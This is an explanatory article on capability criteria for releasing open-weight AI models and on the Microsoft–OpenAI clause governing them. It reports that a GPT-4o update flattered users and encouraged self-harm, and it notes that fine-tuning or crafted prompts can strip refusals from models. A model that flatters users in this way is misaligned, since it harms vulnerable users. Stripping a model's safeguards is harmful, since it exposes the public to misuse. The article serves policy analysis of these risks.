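# Capability criteria for releasing open-weight AI models

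## What a capability criterion for publishing model weights is

A capability criterion is a rule that makes the decision to publish a model's weights depend on what the model can do. Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model turns an input into an output. If the developer puts them on a public website, where anyone can download, run and change the model, it is called an open-weight model. A closed model is available only through a service run by its developer or a licensed partner.

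Such rules matter more now because published models have become good. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, put the leading closed models less than a year ahead of the leading open-weight ones on prominent benchmarks. The skills in biology and programming that make a model worth downloading would also help someone make a weapon or break into a network. Developers, their commercial partners and governments have begun to write rules for releasing model weights, some of which are unclear. For instance, an October 2025 agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI lets OpenAI release open-weight models that meet "requisite capability criteria", but neither company explained the phrase in its announcements.

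### What a download allows

Someone who uses a hosted model sends text to the developer's computers and gets text back. Any filter, log, or account system the developer has placed in between applies to every request. Someone who downloads the weights has the model itself and can run it offline, compress it to fit smaller hardware, inspect its internal workings, give copies to other people, or fine-tune it (train it further on examples they choose).

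Some arrangements fall between keeping a model closed and publishing its weights. For example, some companies let customers fine-tune a closed model through a programming interface without giving them the weights. But the developer's position changes most when it publishes the weights for download, and releasing the training data and code as well makes little further difference.

"Open-weight" is a better term than "open source" for most published AI models, although journalists and companies often use the second. Open-source software comes with everything needed to rebuild it and a licence that permits almost any use. Most published AI models come without the training data or the training code, so nobody outside the company can reproduce them from scratch, and some, such as Meta's Llama models, carry restrictive licences. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) argues that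 the word "open" often overstates how transparent these releases are. It also questions whether licence terms do much to stop misuse, citing allegations that people used Llama models for Chinese military purposes although the licence forbade it.

### What the developer gives up

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes the controls that a developer loses by publishing a model's weights. Users can run the model without any filters that sit outside it. The developer no longer sees their requests, so it cannot monitor use or ban accounts. It also cannot recall the published weights, and a corrected version reaches only those users who choose to install it.

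A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot recall them after release. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI switched back to the previous version. It could not do that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Hugging Face could delete its copy, which would put off casual users, but anyone who had already saved the file could keep using it and post it elsewhere.

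Once a model's weights are published, the only safeguards that remain are those the developer trained into them, and many of these are fragile. Models learn late in training to refuse dangerous requests, and a user can remove this behavior by fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, consider filtering hazardous material out of the training data more durable, reasoning that nobody can reactivate a capability the model never learned. But a user can still supply the missing information by connecting the model to a search tool or a set of documents.

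Safeguards on hosted models also fail. Users regularly find prompts that get around refusals, and customers have used fine-tuning services to remove safeguards from closed models. But the developer of a hosted model can still respond after something goes wrong.

### What the public gains

Publishing weights also has fairly concrete benefits. Researchers who study how models work internally need the weights, and they need the same model to stay available. Companies regularly retire closed models, which makes published results impossible to repeat. A hospital or bank can run a downloaded model on its own machines without sending confidential records to anyone.

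Publication also helps smaller firms compete. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) estimated that training Meta's Llama 2 models took 3.3 million hours of processor time, or about $6 million at cloud prices then. Anyone building on Llama 2 could avoid that expense. Leading models now cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. But Kapoor's group did not expect open models to reduce the dominance of the few companies that sell chips and computing power. Refusing to publish a model gives up these benefits, so a criterion can be too strict as well as too lax.

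### Five questions to ask of a criterion

Two companies can both promise to publish only "safe" models and mean quite different things. To find out what a criterion commits anyone to, one has to ask:

1. What does it measure?
2. Against what level, or against which other model?
3. In what state does the tester examine the model?
4. Who decides whether the model has passed?
5. What follows if it fails?

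Many existing capability criteria appear in frontier safety frameworks, which are developers' published policies on which dangerous capabilities trigger which precautions. "Frontier" means the highest capability that any model has reached at a given date. The first framework appeared in September 2023, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies each promised to write one. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the evaluation organisation METR counted twelve frameworks, nine of which contained capability thresholds. Zhang's *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes the frameworks as nested if-then commitments, in which a company takes the precautions it has listed for a threshold if a model crosses it.

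Capability criteria most often measure a model's ability to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or to automate AI research. A criterion could instead measure general ability, for example with a mathematics benchmark, but that would track danger less closely.

The frameworks differ a good deal in what they compare a model against. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" level for biological and chemical risk if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. In Meta's framework of the same period, the test was whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. A model could easily reach OpenAI's level without reaching Meta's if another tool on the market already offered the same help.

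A test's result can depend on the state of the model when it is tested, which is easy to overlook. A model that refuses every question about pathogens scores zero on a test of pathogen knowledge, whatever it knows. That score may be a reasonable measure for a hosted model, since users will meet the same refusals, but it is of little use for a published model, because fine-tuning can remove them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore holds that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model has to cover malicious fine-tuning, and Tse and colleagues want developers to estimate what a well-resourced attacker could extract from the weights. Even an exact threshold is close to meaningless unless the criterion specifies the state in which the model is tested.

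In a frontier safety framework, the developer decides whether a model is too dangerous to release. Özcan and colleagues note that one company can therefore publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. Outsiders also have trouble checking the decision. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the companies on whether they define acceptable risk in terms an external party could verify, and every one scored below 25%.

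The last question, about failure, has a different answer for open weights than for a hosted service. When a hosted model crosses a threshold, the developer usually adds safeguards and then launches it. Under OpenAI's framework, for example, a model at the High level can be released once the company judges that it has sufficiently reduced the risk. If the safeguards are filters and account bans, this approach doesn't work for open weights. The developer can instead delay release, offer the model only as a hosted service, or start with a small group of vetted users and widen access in stages, which helps only while the weights remain under control.

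### Ceilings and floors, fixed and relative levels

A "capability criterion" can mean either a ceiling, which allows publication only below some level of capability, or a floor, which allows it only above some level. People discussing dangerous capabilities usually mean a ceiling, such as "Do not publish a model that can guide a novice through making a known biological weapon." A company that worries about its reputation might set a floor by refusing to publish anything weaker than the best open-weight model already available.

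A ceiling is also harder to check than a floor. A model satisfies a floor by getting the required score once, under fair conditions. To satisfy a ceiling, the developer has to show that nobody will get the model to do something, including people with more time and better methods than the testers had. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". If he is right, a report that a model stayed under a ceiling means only that a particular set of attempts failed, and how reassuring that is depends on how hard the testers tried.

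A criterion of either type can be fixed or relative. A fixed criterion sets a level that does not change. OpenAI's comparison with the tools of 2021 is fixed because later releases cannot change what was available then. A relative criterion compares the model with others available at the time. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Google DeepMind's framework lets the company consider how much risk a model adds relative to competitors' models when it justifies a deployment. A relative criterion avoids holding back a model when an equally capable one has already been widely downloaded, but the permitted level can rise as rivals release stronger models.

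### Marginal risk

Most relative criteria are based on marginal risk, which is the risk that a release adds to what people can already do with existing models and tools. Kapoor and colleagues set out a procedure for estimating it. The analyst names a specific threat and type of attacker, then works out how much of that harm already happens without open models and which defences exist. With that baseline, the analyst can ask what open models add. Finally, the analyst considers how easily defenders could adapt and writes down the assumptions behind the estimate.

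The added risk differs widely from one threat to another. A language model adds almost none by reciting facts about a pathogen that are also on Wikipedia. The added risk was greater for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Users had fine-tuned open image models to depict particular individuals, the resulting models ran on an ordinary laptop, and Kapoor's group found no defence that looked easy. The group rated the added risk from automated searches for software flaws as low, but that judgement concerned the models of February 2024 and assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. Zhang records that by 2026 Anthropic was withholding its Mythos model from public release over cybersecurity concerns, so the 2024 rating should not be applied to current models without new evidence.

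Marginal risk is a sound concept, but assessing it requires choosing a baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) found that companies variously compare their models with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model, or a competitor's. A new model might add a lot of risk compared with the internet of 2021 but none compared with a model a rival released last month. Small increases in risk also accumulate, which is why the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) holds that companies or regulators must first set a tolerable level of total risk. Marginal risk alone does not settle whether to publish, because it leaves out the benefits of releasing the model and the downsides of withholding it.

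### Why developers measure capability instead of risk

A capability criterion is based on what a model can do, whereas other industries set limits on risk directly. American aviation rules, for example, hold that failures which would prevent continued safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, consider risk limits more principled but do not recommend relying on them for AI yet, because estimates of how likely a given model is to cause a given harm are still highly unreliable. A company can test a model's capabilities before release. It can measure training compute even earlier and more easily, but compute is a much poorer guide to danger, and they consider it useful only for identifying models that deserve a closer look. They recommend deciding how much risk is acceptable,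 working out which capabilities would push risk above that level, and then basing decisions on those capabilities.

Substituting capability for risk leaves out other factors. Risk depends on how many people want to do harm and how competent they are, and a capability test usually rests on an unstated assumption about this. Risk also depends on defences. A model that can design a dangerous DNA sequence is a smaller threat when DNA manufacturers screen their orders, so whether it is acceptable to publish could change from year to year.

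Koessler and colleagues point out that a capability threshold can be too strict if it ignores other factors that may prevent harm, such as malicious actors having no access to the model. Publishing the weights removes that obstacle. Capability is therefore a closer proxy for risk when the weights are public than when the model is a hosted service, though still an imperfect one.

The largest open-weight models still need expensive hardware to run and expertise to fine-tune, so Tse and colleagues expect the danger from frontier models to come mainly from well-resourced groups. These barriers give less protection than they seem to, because once one competent team has removed the refusals and posted the altered weights, everyone else can download the result and pay only for the hardware to run it.

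## The open-weight clause in the Microsoft–OpenAI agreement

Microsoft had bought special rights to OpenAI's models long before the October 2025 agreement. In September 2020, Statt reported in *Microsoft exclusively licenses OpenAI’s groundbreaking GPT-3 text generation model* that Microsoft could use the technology behind GPT-3, an early language model, in its own products. According to Warren (2025) in *OpenAI’s open language model is imminent*, a broader deal in 2023 gave Microsoft access to most of OpenAI's models and the exclusive right to sell them to businesses through Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service.

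### Why open release conflicts with exclusivity

When an owner grants an exclusive licence, it permits another party to use something and promises not to give anyone else the same permission. A developer that publishes a model's weights under an open licence gives everybody permission to use them, so it can't keep that promise for that model unless the contract makes an exception.

Microsoft had a second privilege, which open release undermines less directly. OpenAI could offer its API (the interface through which other companies' software sends requests to a model) only on Azure. If Amazon downloads a published OpenAI model and sells access to it, its customers use Amazon's interface, so OpenAI has arguably kept its promise. But that promise is worth much less to Microsoft once customers can get an OpenAI model from any cloud company.

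Warren reported that Microsoft received 20% of OpenAI's revenue from ChatGPT and the API, and paid OpenAI 20% of what Azure earned from selling OpenAI's models. At those rates, a customer who spent $100 on OpenAI's own API brought Microsoft $20, and one who spent $100 through Azure brought it $80 before costs. If the customer instead ran an open-weight OpenAI model on Amazon's servers, Amazon might owe OpenAI nothing, and Microsoft would then have no revenue to share. Warren thought an open model could lead some Azure customers to drop more expensive options or move to a rival.

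OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b in August 2025. Amazon announced that its cloud customers could use OpenAI models for the first time. Bort (2025) described this as a partnership between the two companies in *For the first time, OpenAI models are available on AWS*, although Amazon could have downloaded the files like anyone else. Google added the models to its own cloud within days, according to AWSInsider's *AWS Jumps on OpenAI's gpt-oss Open-Weight AI Model Bandwagon* (2025). Microsoft offered them on both Azure and Windows, as Visual Studio Magazine's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss Powers Hybrid AI Across Azure and Windows* reported.

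### The wording of the clause

Almost three months later, on 28 October 2025, the companies announced a new agreement in *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership*, which OpenAI (2025) and Microsoft (2025) each posted on their own sites. The permission is the last of eleven items in a list of changes: "OpenAI is now able to release open weight models that meet requisite capability criteria."

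The words "now able" are puzzling, because OpenAI had already released two such models. Microsoft may have consented to gpt-oss separately during the contract renegotiation, which was already under way in July. Or the old contract may have been unclear about open weights, and the new clause may have settled a disagreement. OpenAI may even have been free to publish whatever it liked before accepting a new restriction, which the companies announced as a permission. The announcement doesn't show which explanation is right.

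It also leaves out nearly everything one would need to apply the clause:

- **The criteria.** "Requisite" means required, but the companies did not specify whether the requirement comes from their contract, from OpenAI's own safety policy or from somewhere else.
- **The measure.** The criteria could concern scores on general benchmarks, dangerous skills, or distance from OpenAI's best model. Nor is it clear whether a tester would examine the model as published or after fine-tuning.
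- **The judge.** OpenAI might decide for itself whether a model qualifies, or Microsoft might have to agree.
- **The remedy.** The companies announced no consequence for publishing a model that fails.

Because nobody can recall published weights, the missing remedy matters more here than in an ordinary licensing dispute. If Microsoft objected only after publication, it could perhaps claim compensation, but it could not regain its exclusive position in that model.

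The companies were more specific elsewhere in the same announcement. They said that an independent panel would verify any claim of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and that compute would be the measure for certain Microsoft models. So they were willing to publish at least the outline of a test in those cases.

### The search for the contract

The announcement summarises a contract that presumably defines the criteria. On 29 October, Microsoft (2025) filed a Form 8-K, the report that American companies file after a significant event. Its exhibit on the partnership is a copy of the blog post rather than the full contract, and it gives no further detail about open weights.

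OpenAI has also described its dependence on Microsoft to prospective investors, in a document resembling a share prospectus that CNBC obtained in March 2026. In the passages quoted in Mint's *OpenAI warns Microsoft could be a ‘risk factor’ in its business*, OpenAI warns that it could suffer if Microsoft changed or ended the partnership, but the passages do not mention open weights.

A real prospectus could reveal more about the capability criteria. OpenAI announced in June 2026 that it had submitted a draft registration statement to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, according to Mint's *After Anthropic, OpenAI files for IPO that could top $1 trillion*. The draft is confidential. According to SmartAsset's *OpenAI Stock IPO*, OpenAI must make it public at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, has ruled out a listing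 before 2027. Companies generally have to file their most important contracts with a prospectus, but they can black out some sensitive terms, which could well include the capability criteria.

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI could also have revealed more about the contract, since it partly concerned whether Microsoft had helped OpenAI break its commitments as a nonprofit. In May 2026 a jury rejected the suit because Musk had brought it too late, so the verdict did not depend on what the open-weight clause means.

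Without the contract, readers can only infer the criteria from the wording of one sentence and the circumstances in which the companies wrote it. The criteria have at least three plausible readings: they could set a maximum capability to protect Microsoft's business, a maximum to protect the public, or a minimum to keep weak models from being released under OpenAI's name.

### A commercial ceiling

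On the commercial reading, OpenAI may publish a model only if it is too weak to threaten the products that Microsoft has paid to sell. The capability limit would probably be relative to current models, because a model that competes with Azure's best offering one year may be nearly worthless the next. For example, the contract could require a published model to be less capable, by some margin, than the strongest model OpenAI sells through its API, though neither company has announced such a rule.

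The best evidence for this reading is that OpenAI needed Microsoft's agreement to publish weights, because of Microsoft's exclusive rights. The items listed just before the open-weight clause also concern business: OpenAI's promise to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, the end of Microsoft's right of first refusal on OpenAI's computing contracts, and permission to serve American national security customers on any cloud. Gartner's *The Next Chapter of Microsoft—OpenAI* (2025) likewise grouped the open-weight permission with changes that give customers more choice about where to run OpenAI's products.

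The gpt-oss models are only loosely consistent with a commercial ceiling. ETCentric's *Open-Weight Models Are a First from OpenAI in AWS Catalog* (2025) describes gpt-oss-120b as comparable on core reasoning to o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller closed models, and compares gpt-oss-20b with the older o3-mini. OpenAI therefore did not publish anything close to its most capable system. However, a free model that matches o4-mini is a direct substitute for it, so any commercial ceiling in force at the time must have allowed some competition with paid products. OpenAI also published the models before the companies announced the clause, so the models may never have had to meet its criteria.

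I don't think Microsoft's quick adoption of gpt-oss shows that it had no commercial objection to the release. Once the models were published, refusing to host them would only have sent interested customers to Amazon or Google.

### A safety ceiling

The clause could instead bar OpenAI from publishing a model with dangerous skills. Frontier safety frameworks, including OpenAI's own, usually call such skills "capabilities", and OpenAI had tested gpt-oss for them before publishing it. Microsoft would have reasons to want such a limit. It owned about 27% of OpenAI's new for-profit company after the restructuring, so a disaster involving a published OpenAI model could embarrass Microsoft and lose it a great deal of money.

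Some readers have assumed that the open-weight criteria are a safety measure. TelecomTalk reported that the models must meet "specific safety and capability" requirements, but the word "safety" does not appear in the clause. The companies did use it elsewhere in the list, where they extended Microsoft's rights to post-AGI models "with appropriate safety guardrails". If they had meant the open-weight criteria as a safety measure, they could easily have said so, and it would have been good publicity.

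Although OpenAI already had a safety framework, it may have put such a rule in its contract with Microsoft to make the safety limit harder to relax. OpenAI can rewrite its own framework, but it can't change the contract without Microsoft's consent. However, Microsoft would be the one enforcing the limit, and it has a financial interest in keeping OpenAI's models closed.

### A floor on quality

Taken by itself, the phrase "meet requisite capability criteria" sounds most like a minimum, because people usually meet a requirement by being good enough, as when an applicant meets the criteria for a job. But the phrase can also describe a maximum, as when a suitcase meets an airline's size criteria by being small enough.

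A floor would stop OpenAI from publishing models too weak to be useful, which might matter to Microsoft as a shareholder and as a company that hosts them. But a floor alone would let OpenAI publish its strongest model, the release that would most damage an exclusive licence. OpenAI also has little need for a contract to discourage it from publishing a bad model, because it has its own reputation to protect. The comparison with o4-mini doesn't help to show whether the clause sets a floor or a ceiling, because a model of that strength could meet both a modest floor and a generous ceiling.

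"Criteria" is plural, so the contract may contain several tests of different kinds, but the clause as it stood in October 2025 was most likely meant mainly as a commercial ceiling on capability. That would explain both why Microsoft had a say and why it would want a limit. A safety purpose would explain the vocabulary but not the absence of any reference to safety, and a capability floor would leave Microsoft's main interest unprotected.

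### The end of exclusivity in April 2026

OpenAI's large deal with Amazon in February 2026 strained the agreement. According to The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI’s technology*, Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion and became the only outside cloud company to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for business customers. OpenAI also added $100 billion over eight years to an existing $38 billion contract for Amazon's cloud services. The article mentions no condition on publishing weights among these terms.

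Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement on the day of the Amazon announcement that the October terms had not changed, which implies that the open-weight clause was still in force. Microsoft kept its exclusive licence, and Azure remained the only host for "stateless" APIs, which handle each request without keeping a memory of earlier ones. Amazon could therefore run gpt-oss on its own machines, but stateless requests to OpenAI's closed models had to go to Azure, even when they came through a partnership with Amazon.

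Microsoft and OpenAI soon disagreed again. CRN's *Microsoft, OpenAI Alter Partnership Terms, Revenue Share* cites a *Financial Times* report from March that Microsoft had considered suing Amazon and OpenAI over their arrangement. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, citing The Information, says OpenAI's plan to sell through Amazon was the immediate reason for new negotiations.

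The companies announced the outcome on 27 April 2026. In *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership*, OpenAI (2026) listed these changes and continuing terms:

- Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive.
- OpenAI can serve all its products on any cloud. Azure remains the primary cloud and gets products first, with an exception for cases where Microsoft does not support what they need.
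- Microsoft stops paying OpenAI a share of its revenue.
- OpenAI keeps paying Microsoft a share through 2030, at the same percentage, up to a total cap.
- Microsoft remains a major shareholder.

The announcement does not mention open weights or list the October terms that remain in force. An amendment normally leaves the rest of a contract unchanged, so the capability criteria may well still apply. But the companies published only a short summary, and they could have removed the criteria without announcing it.

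Some secondary reports mistakenly present the open-weight permission as part of the April deal rather than the October one. Multibagg AI lists it among the updated terms in an article about the non-exclusive licence. AllMind AI's *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership*, which shares its title with the April announcement, lists both the permission and Azure's API exclusivity, which the April amendment ended. The Decoder had already reported the permission in its coverage of the October deal, and CRN's list of the April changes correctly omits it.

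### What the amendment does to the three readings

The commercial reading loses most of its original justification because OpenAI can now license the same model to Amazon or Google, so Microsoft no longer has an exclusive right that an open release would destroy. Microsoft still has some interest in OpenAI's sales because it receives a share of the revenue. AI Magazine's *OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn in New Deal* puts the cap on these payments at $38 billion. If the rate is still the 20% that Warren reported, and the cap covers only payments made at that rate, OpenAI would reach it after $190 billion of qualifying revenue. An open model that took away some paying customers would reduce Microsoft's total income from these payments only if OpenAI's qualifying revenue fell short of that amount by the end of 2030. Otherwise, the lost sales would only delay the payments.

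Microsoft's shareholding gives it another reason to care about lost sales, but OpenAI's management and other shareholders have the same reason. The shareholding is therefore a weak explanation for a special restriction in Microsoft's contract.

Azure's right to receive products first could create a new difficulty for open releases, because every cloud company can download weights as soon as OpenAI posts them on a public site. If published weights count as an OpenAI "product", OpenAI might have to give them to Azure before posting them. The April announcement does not define "product".

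The end of exclusivity does not affect the safety reading in the same way, because a model is equally dangerous whether one cloud company or five can sell it. The case for a floor is also about as weak as before. If the contract ever becomes public, it could provide evidence of the criteria's original purpose. The commercial reading would be favoured if the companies dropped the criteria in April along with exclusivity. If they deliberately kept them, a safety purpose would look more likely than it does now, but the criteria's presence alone would not show that the choice was deliberate, since contracts often retain outdated terms.

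### The attorneys general's conditions

Like Microsoft, the attorneys general of Delaware and California had influence over OpenAI's releases. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and state attorneys general supervise nonprofits on behalf of the public. OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware and has its headquarters in California, so it needed to satisfy both attorneys general when it wanted to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. Both agreed not to object, on conditions that OpenAI accepted in October 2025.

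The conditions keep the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, in control of the company's safety decisions. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees how OpenAI develops and releases models. In a memorandum signed with OpenAI, the California Attorney General (2025) recorded that the committee can require safety measures, including halting a release, even "where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the same power. Neither document mentions open weights, but both refer to model releases in general, which plainly include publishing weights.

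The committee can therefore stop OpenAI from publishing a model that meets both OpenAI's safety framework and the criteria agreed with Microsoft. The attorneys general's terms give the committee no power to waive Microsoft's criteria. California also required a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, which goes further than a power to intervene when something looks wrong.

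Several other conditions are meant to keep commercial pressure out of these decisions. On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The committee's chair, initially the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the nonprofit's board but not on the company's. He can observe the company's board meetings and receives the information its directors get, including any further safety information.

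Not For Private Gain, a group that had criticised OpenAI's original restructuring plan, considered the result much better, but its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) also identifies weaknesses in the committee's position. The terms do not fully define the committee's powers, and part of the definition appears to be in an unpublished document from September 2024. At the time, the nonprofit and the company had the same board members apart from one director. The nonprofit will also receive extra shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which the group feared could bias the committee towards releasing models quickly. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported that important questions about the safeguards remained unanswered. OpenAI did not respond when CalMatters asked for details on how the company would protect the foundation's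 independence.

The committee's power to halt a release is useful for open weights only if the committee exercises it before publication. The attorneys general are in an even weaker position. According to Not For Private Gain, they could intervene if the committee let a dangerous release go ahead for commercial reasons. But the California memorandum does not require OpenAI to notify the state before it releases a model. It requires advance notice of changes to the committee's authority and of certain corporate changes, such as a sale of control or a move out of California. The state could therefore learn of an open-weight release only when the public does.

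## How the same partnership defined other capability tests

Microsoft and OpenAI had tied contract terms to AI capabilities for six years before they announced the open-weight criteria. Journalists and a court case have revealed much more about those other tests than about the open-weight criteria. Most of the tests concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most human work. They show what can go wrong when a lot of money depends on a loosely worded test, but we can't infer from them what "requisite capability criteria" means.

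### The AGI clause of 2019

When Microsoft first invested in July 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI's Charter, its 2018 statement of principles, already defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The 2019 contract used almost the same words. The contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Musk's lawsuit, according to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (TechYes, 2026).

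That definition is too vague to use as a test, though it is fine for a mission statement. "Most" work could mean most occupations, most hours or most wages, and it is unclear whether physical work counts. Fortune (2025) paraphrased OpenAI's public definition as a system that does most economically valuable *cognitive* tasks at least as well as a human. That version excludes physical work such as plumbing and only requires the system to match humans, so a system could meet it years before meeting the contract's definition.

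OpenAI's board had sole authority to decide that AGI had arrived. *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* (Ticong, 2025) reports that after such a decision, Microsoft could keep using the models it already had but risked losing access to later ones. The contract also barred Microsoft from using OpenAI's research to build AGI by itself. According to The Information, Microsoft's executives had few reservations about the provision in 2019 because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy.

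The clause seemed a much bigger concession once Microsoft had built Copilot and other products on OpenAI's models. OpenAI was both the developer and the judge of whether its system qualified, and a positive verdict would free it from obligations to its largest investor. The possibility of declaring AGI gave OpenAI leverage in negotiations even if it never did so. Microsoft also had a reason to dispute any declaration, however good the evidence, because agreeing would mean losing access. Reuters' *Microsoft and OpenAI dueling over artificial general intelligence, The Information reports* (2025) described a standoff in June 2025, in which Microsoft asked OpenAI to remove the clause and OpenAI refused.

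Accounts differ on how much Microsoft stood to lose. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* cites a source who told The Information that Microsoft would get access to any technology OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it was AGI. The Information later reported the same date but said OpenAI's board could end access sooner by deciding that AGI had arrived. The later account fits events better, because Microsoft fought to remove the clause and probably wouldn't have done so if it posed no risk.

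### The $100 billion definition

The Information reported in December 2024 that a 2023 agreement between the companies contained a financial test. According to the passage Willison quotes, OpenAI would achieve AGI "only when" it had systems able to generate the maximum total profits that its earliest investors, including Microsoft, could claim. OpenAI had capped those investors' returns. According to documents it gave to investors, the total was about $100 billion. The 2023 agreement was still secret, and the contract released at the trial was the 2019 one, which can't be used to confirm the figure.

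Other evidence makes the amount plausible. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) describes planning documents from early 2023, disclosed at the Musk trial, in which Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion by then, aimed for a $92 billion return. One company's target differs from a limit on several investors' profits, but the two amounts are similar.

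The reported wording was about the *ability* to generate profit, so somebody would have to make a forecast, even though profit itself looks easier to measure than AGI. It is unclear whether a system would qualify if it needed 20 years to earn the money, or if a rival could undercut it the next year. OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029, so for a long time nobody could have used its accounts to check whether a system met the test.

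It is also unclear how the profit test related to the original definition. In The Decoder's summary, a system had to outperform humans at most commercially valuable work and also be able to earn the $100 billion. Ticong describes a declaration of AGI and a set level of profitability as separate triggers, either of which could end Microsoft's access. If both conditions were required, OpenAI's board could no longer leave the partnership just by announcing a breakthrough, and Microsoft's access was safe until it could expect its full return. If either was enough, the profit test gave OpenAI a second way out. The phrase "only when" favours the reading that both were required, which is also the version Microsoft had reason to sign.

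The profit definition would have written into the contract something like a scenario the financial columnist Matt Levine joked about in 2023, in which OpenAI's board hands investors a cheque for their capped return and says "bye". The definition makes sense as protection for an investor, but it's a strange measure of capability. A mediocre assistant might pass if it had a billion subscribers, and a brilliant system might fail if OpenAI used it only for unpaid medical research. The definition would be useless as a ceiling on open-weight models, because a developer earns little directly from a file that anyone can download, so almost any model would fall below the limit.

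### The expert panel of October 2025

Under the October 2025 agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI, the independent expert panel could verify AGI only after OpenAI had declared it. The announcement gives the panel no power to investigate on its own initiative and Microsoft no right to request a review. The panel could reject a premature declaration but could do nothing if OpenAI did not declare a system that qualified. This protected Microsoft against the more likely abuse, since OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI early.

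The agreement also reduced what Microsoft would lose if OpenAI reached AGI. Microsoft's rights to models and products would now last through 2032 and cover models developed after AGI. However, a positive verdict would make its licence and Azure's right to host OpenAI's API non-exclusive. It would also end OpenAI's revenue-share payments and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, although the research rights would expire in 2030 anyway.

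Those payments still gave the two companies a reason to argue about whether AGI had arrived. If OpenAI had $50 billion of qualifying revenue in a year, it would owe Microsoft $10 billion at the reported rate of 20%, so a one-year disagreement would be worth $10 billion to whichever company won it.

Neither company published the definition that the panel would apply. In a joint statement with Microsoft in February 2026, OpenAI (2026) confirmed that the contractual definition and the process for applying it were unchanged, but did not spell out either. The October announcement also omits who would appoint the experts, what access they would have to the model, how certain they would have to be and how long they could take. Replacing an interested judge with an independent panel removes a conflict of interest but doesn't clarify the question, and with a vague definition the outcome could depend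 mostly on who sits on the panel.

### Compute thresholds for Microsoft's own models

The October agreement freed Microsoft to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If Microsoft used OpenAI's intellectual property to do so before OpenAI declared AGI, its models would be subject to compute thresholds, which the two companies described as "significantly larger than the size of systems used to train leading models today". Ticong takes these thresholds to be upper limits. This is the natural reading, because OpenAI would want to stop Microsoft from using OpenAI's methods to overtake it with a much larger training run.

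Microsoft's right to use OpenAI's technology in this way therefore depended on how much computing it used, not on what the resulting model could do. Microsoft could tell before training whether a planned model would stay within the limit, whereas an AGI panel could decide only after the system existed. The limit was well above the leading systems of 2025, so Microsoft could start building competitive models straight away.

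The companies published no number and named no auditor. "The size of systems" could mean the number of chips in a data centre or the total calculations in a training run. These measures differ because a company can do the same number of calculations on fewer chips by running them for longer. A fixed compute limit also becomes looser as training methods improve, because the same computing power then produces a stronger model.

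In the announcement, the compute thresholds apply until AGI is "declared", whereas the revenue share continues until the panel has "verified" it. Read literally, this wording would let OpenAI release Microsoft from the compute limit by declaring AGI, even if the panel later rejected the declaration. That would give OpenAI at least one reason not to declare AGI too early, although the announcement may simply be less precise than the contract.

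### Why dates replaced the capability trigger

An amendment that OpenAI announced in April 2026 removed the capability test from its payments to Microsoft. The payments now run through 2030, subject to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". According to Quartz, Microsoft no longer needs to assess whether OpenAI has reached AGI before working out what it is owed.

OpenAI could no longer end its payments to Microsoft early by declaring that it had reached AGI. In return, Microsoft accepted a cap on the total payments and lost its exclusivity.

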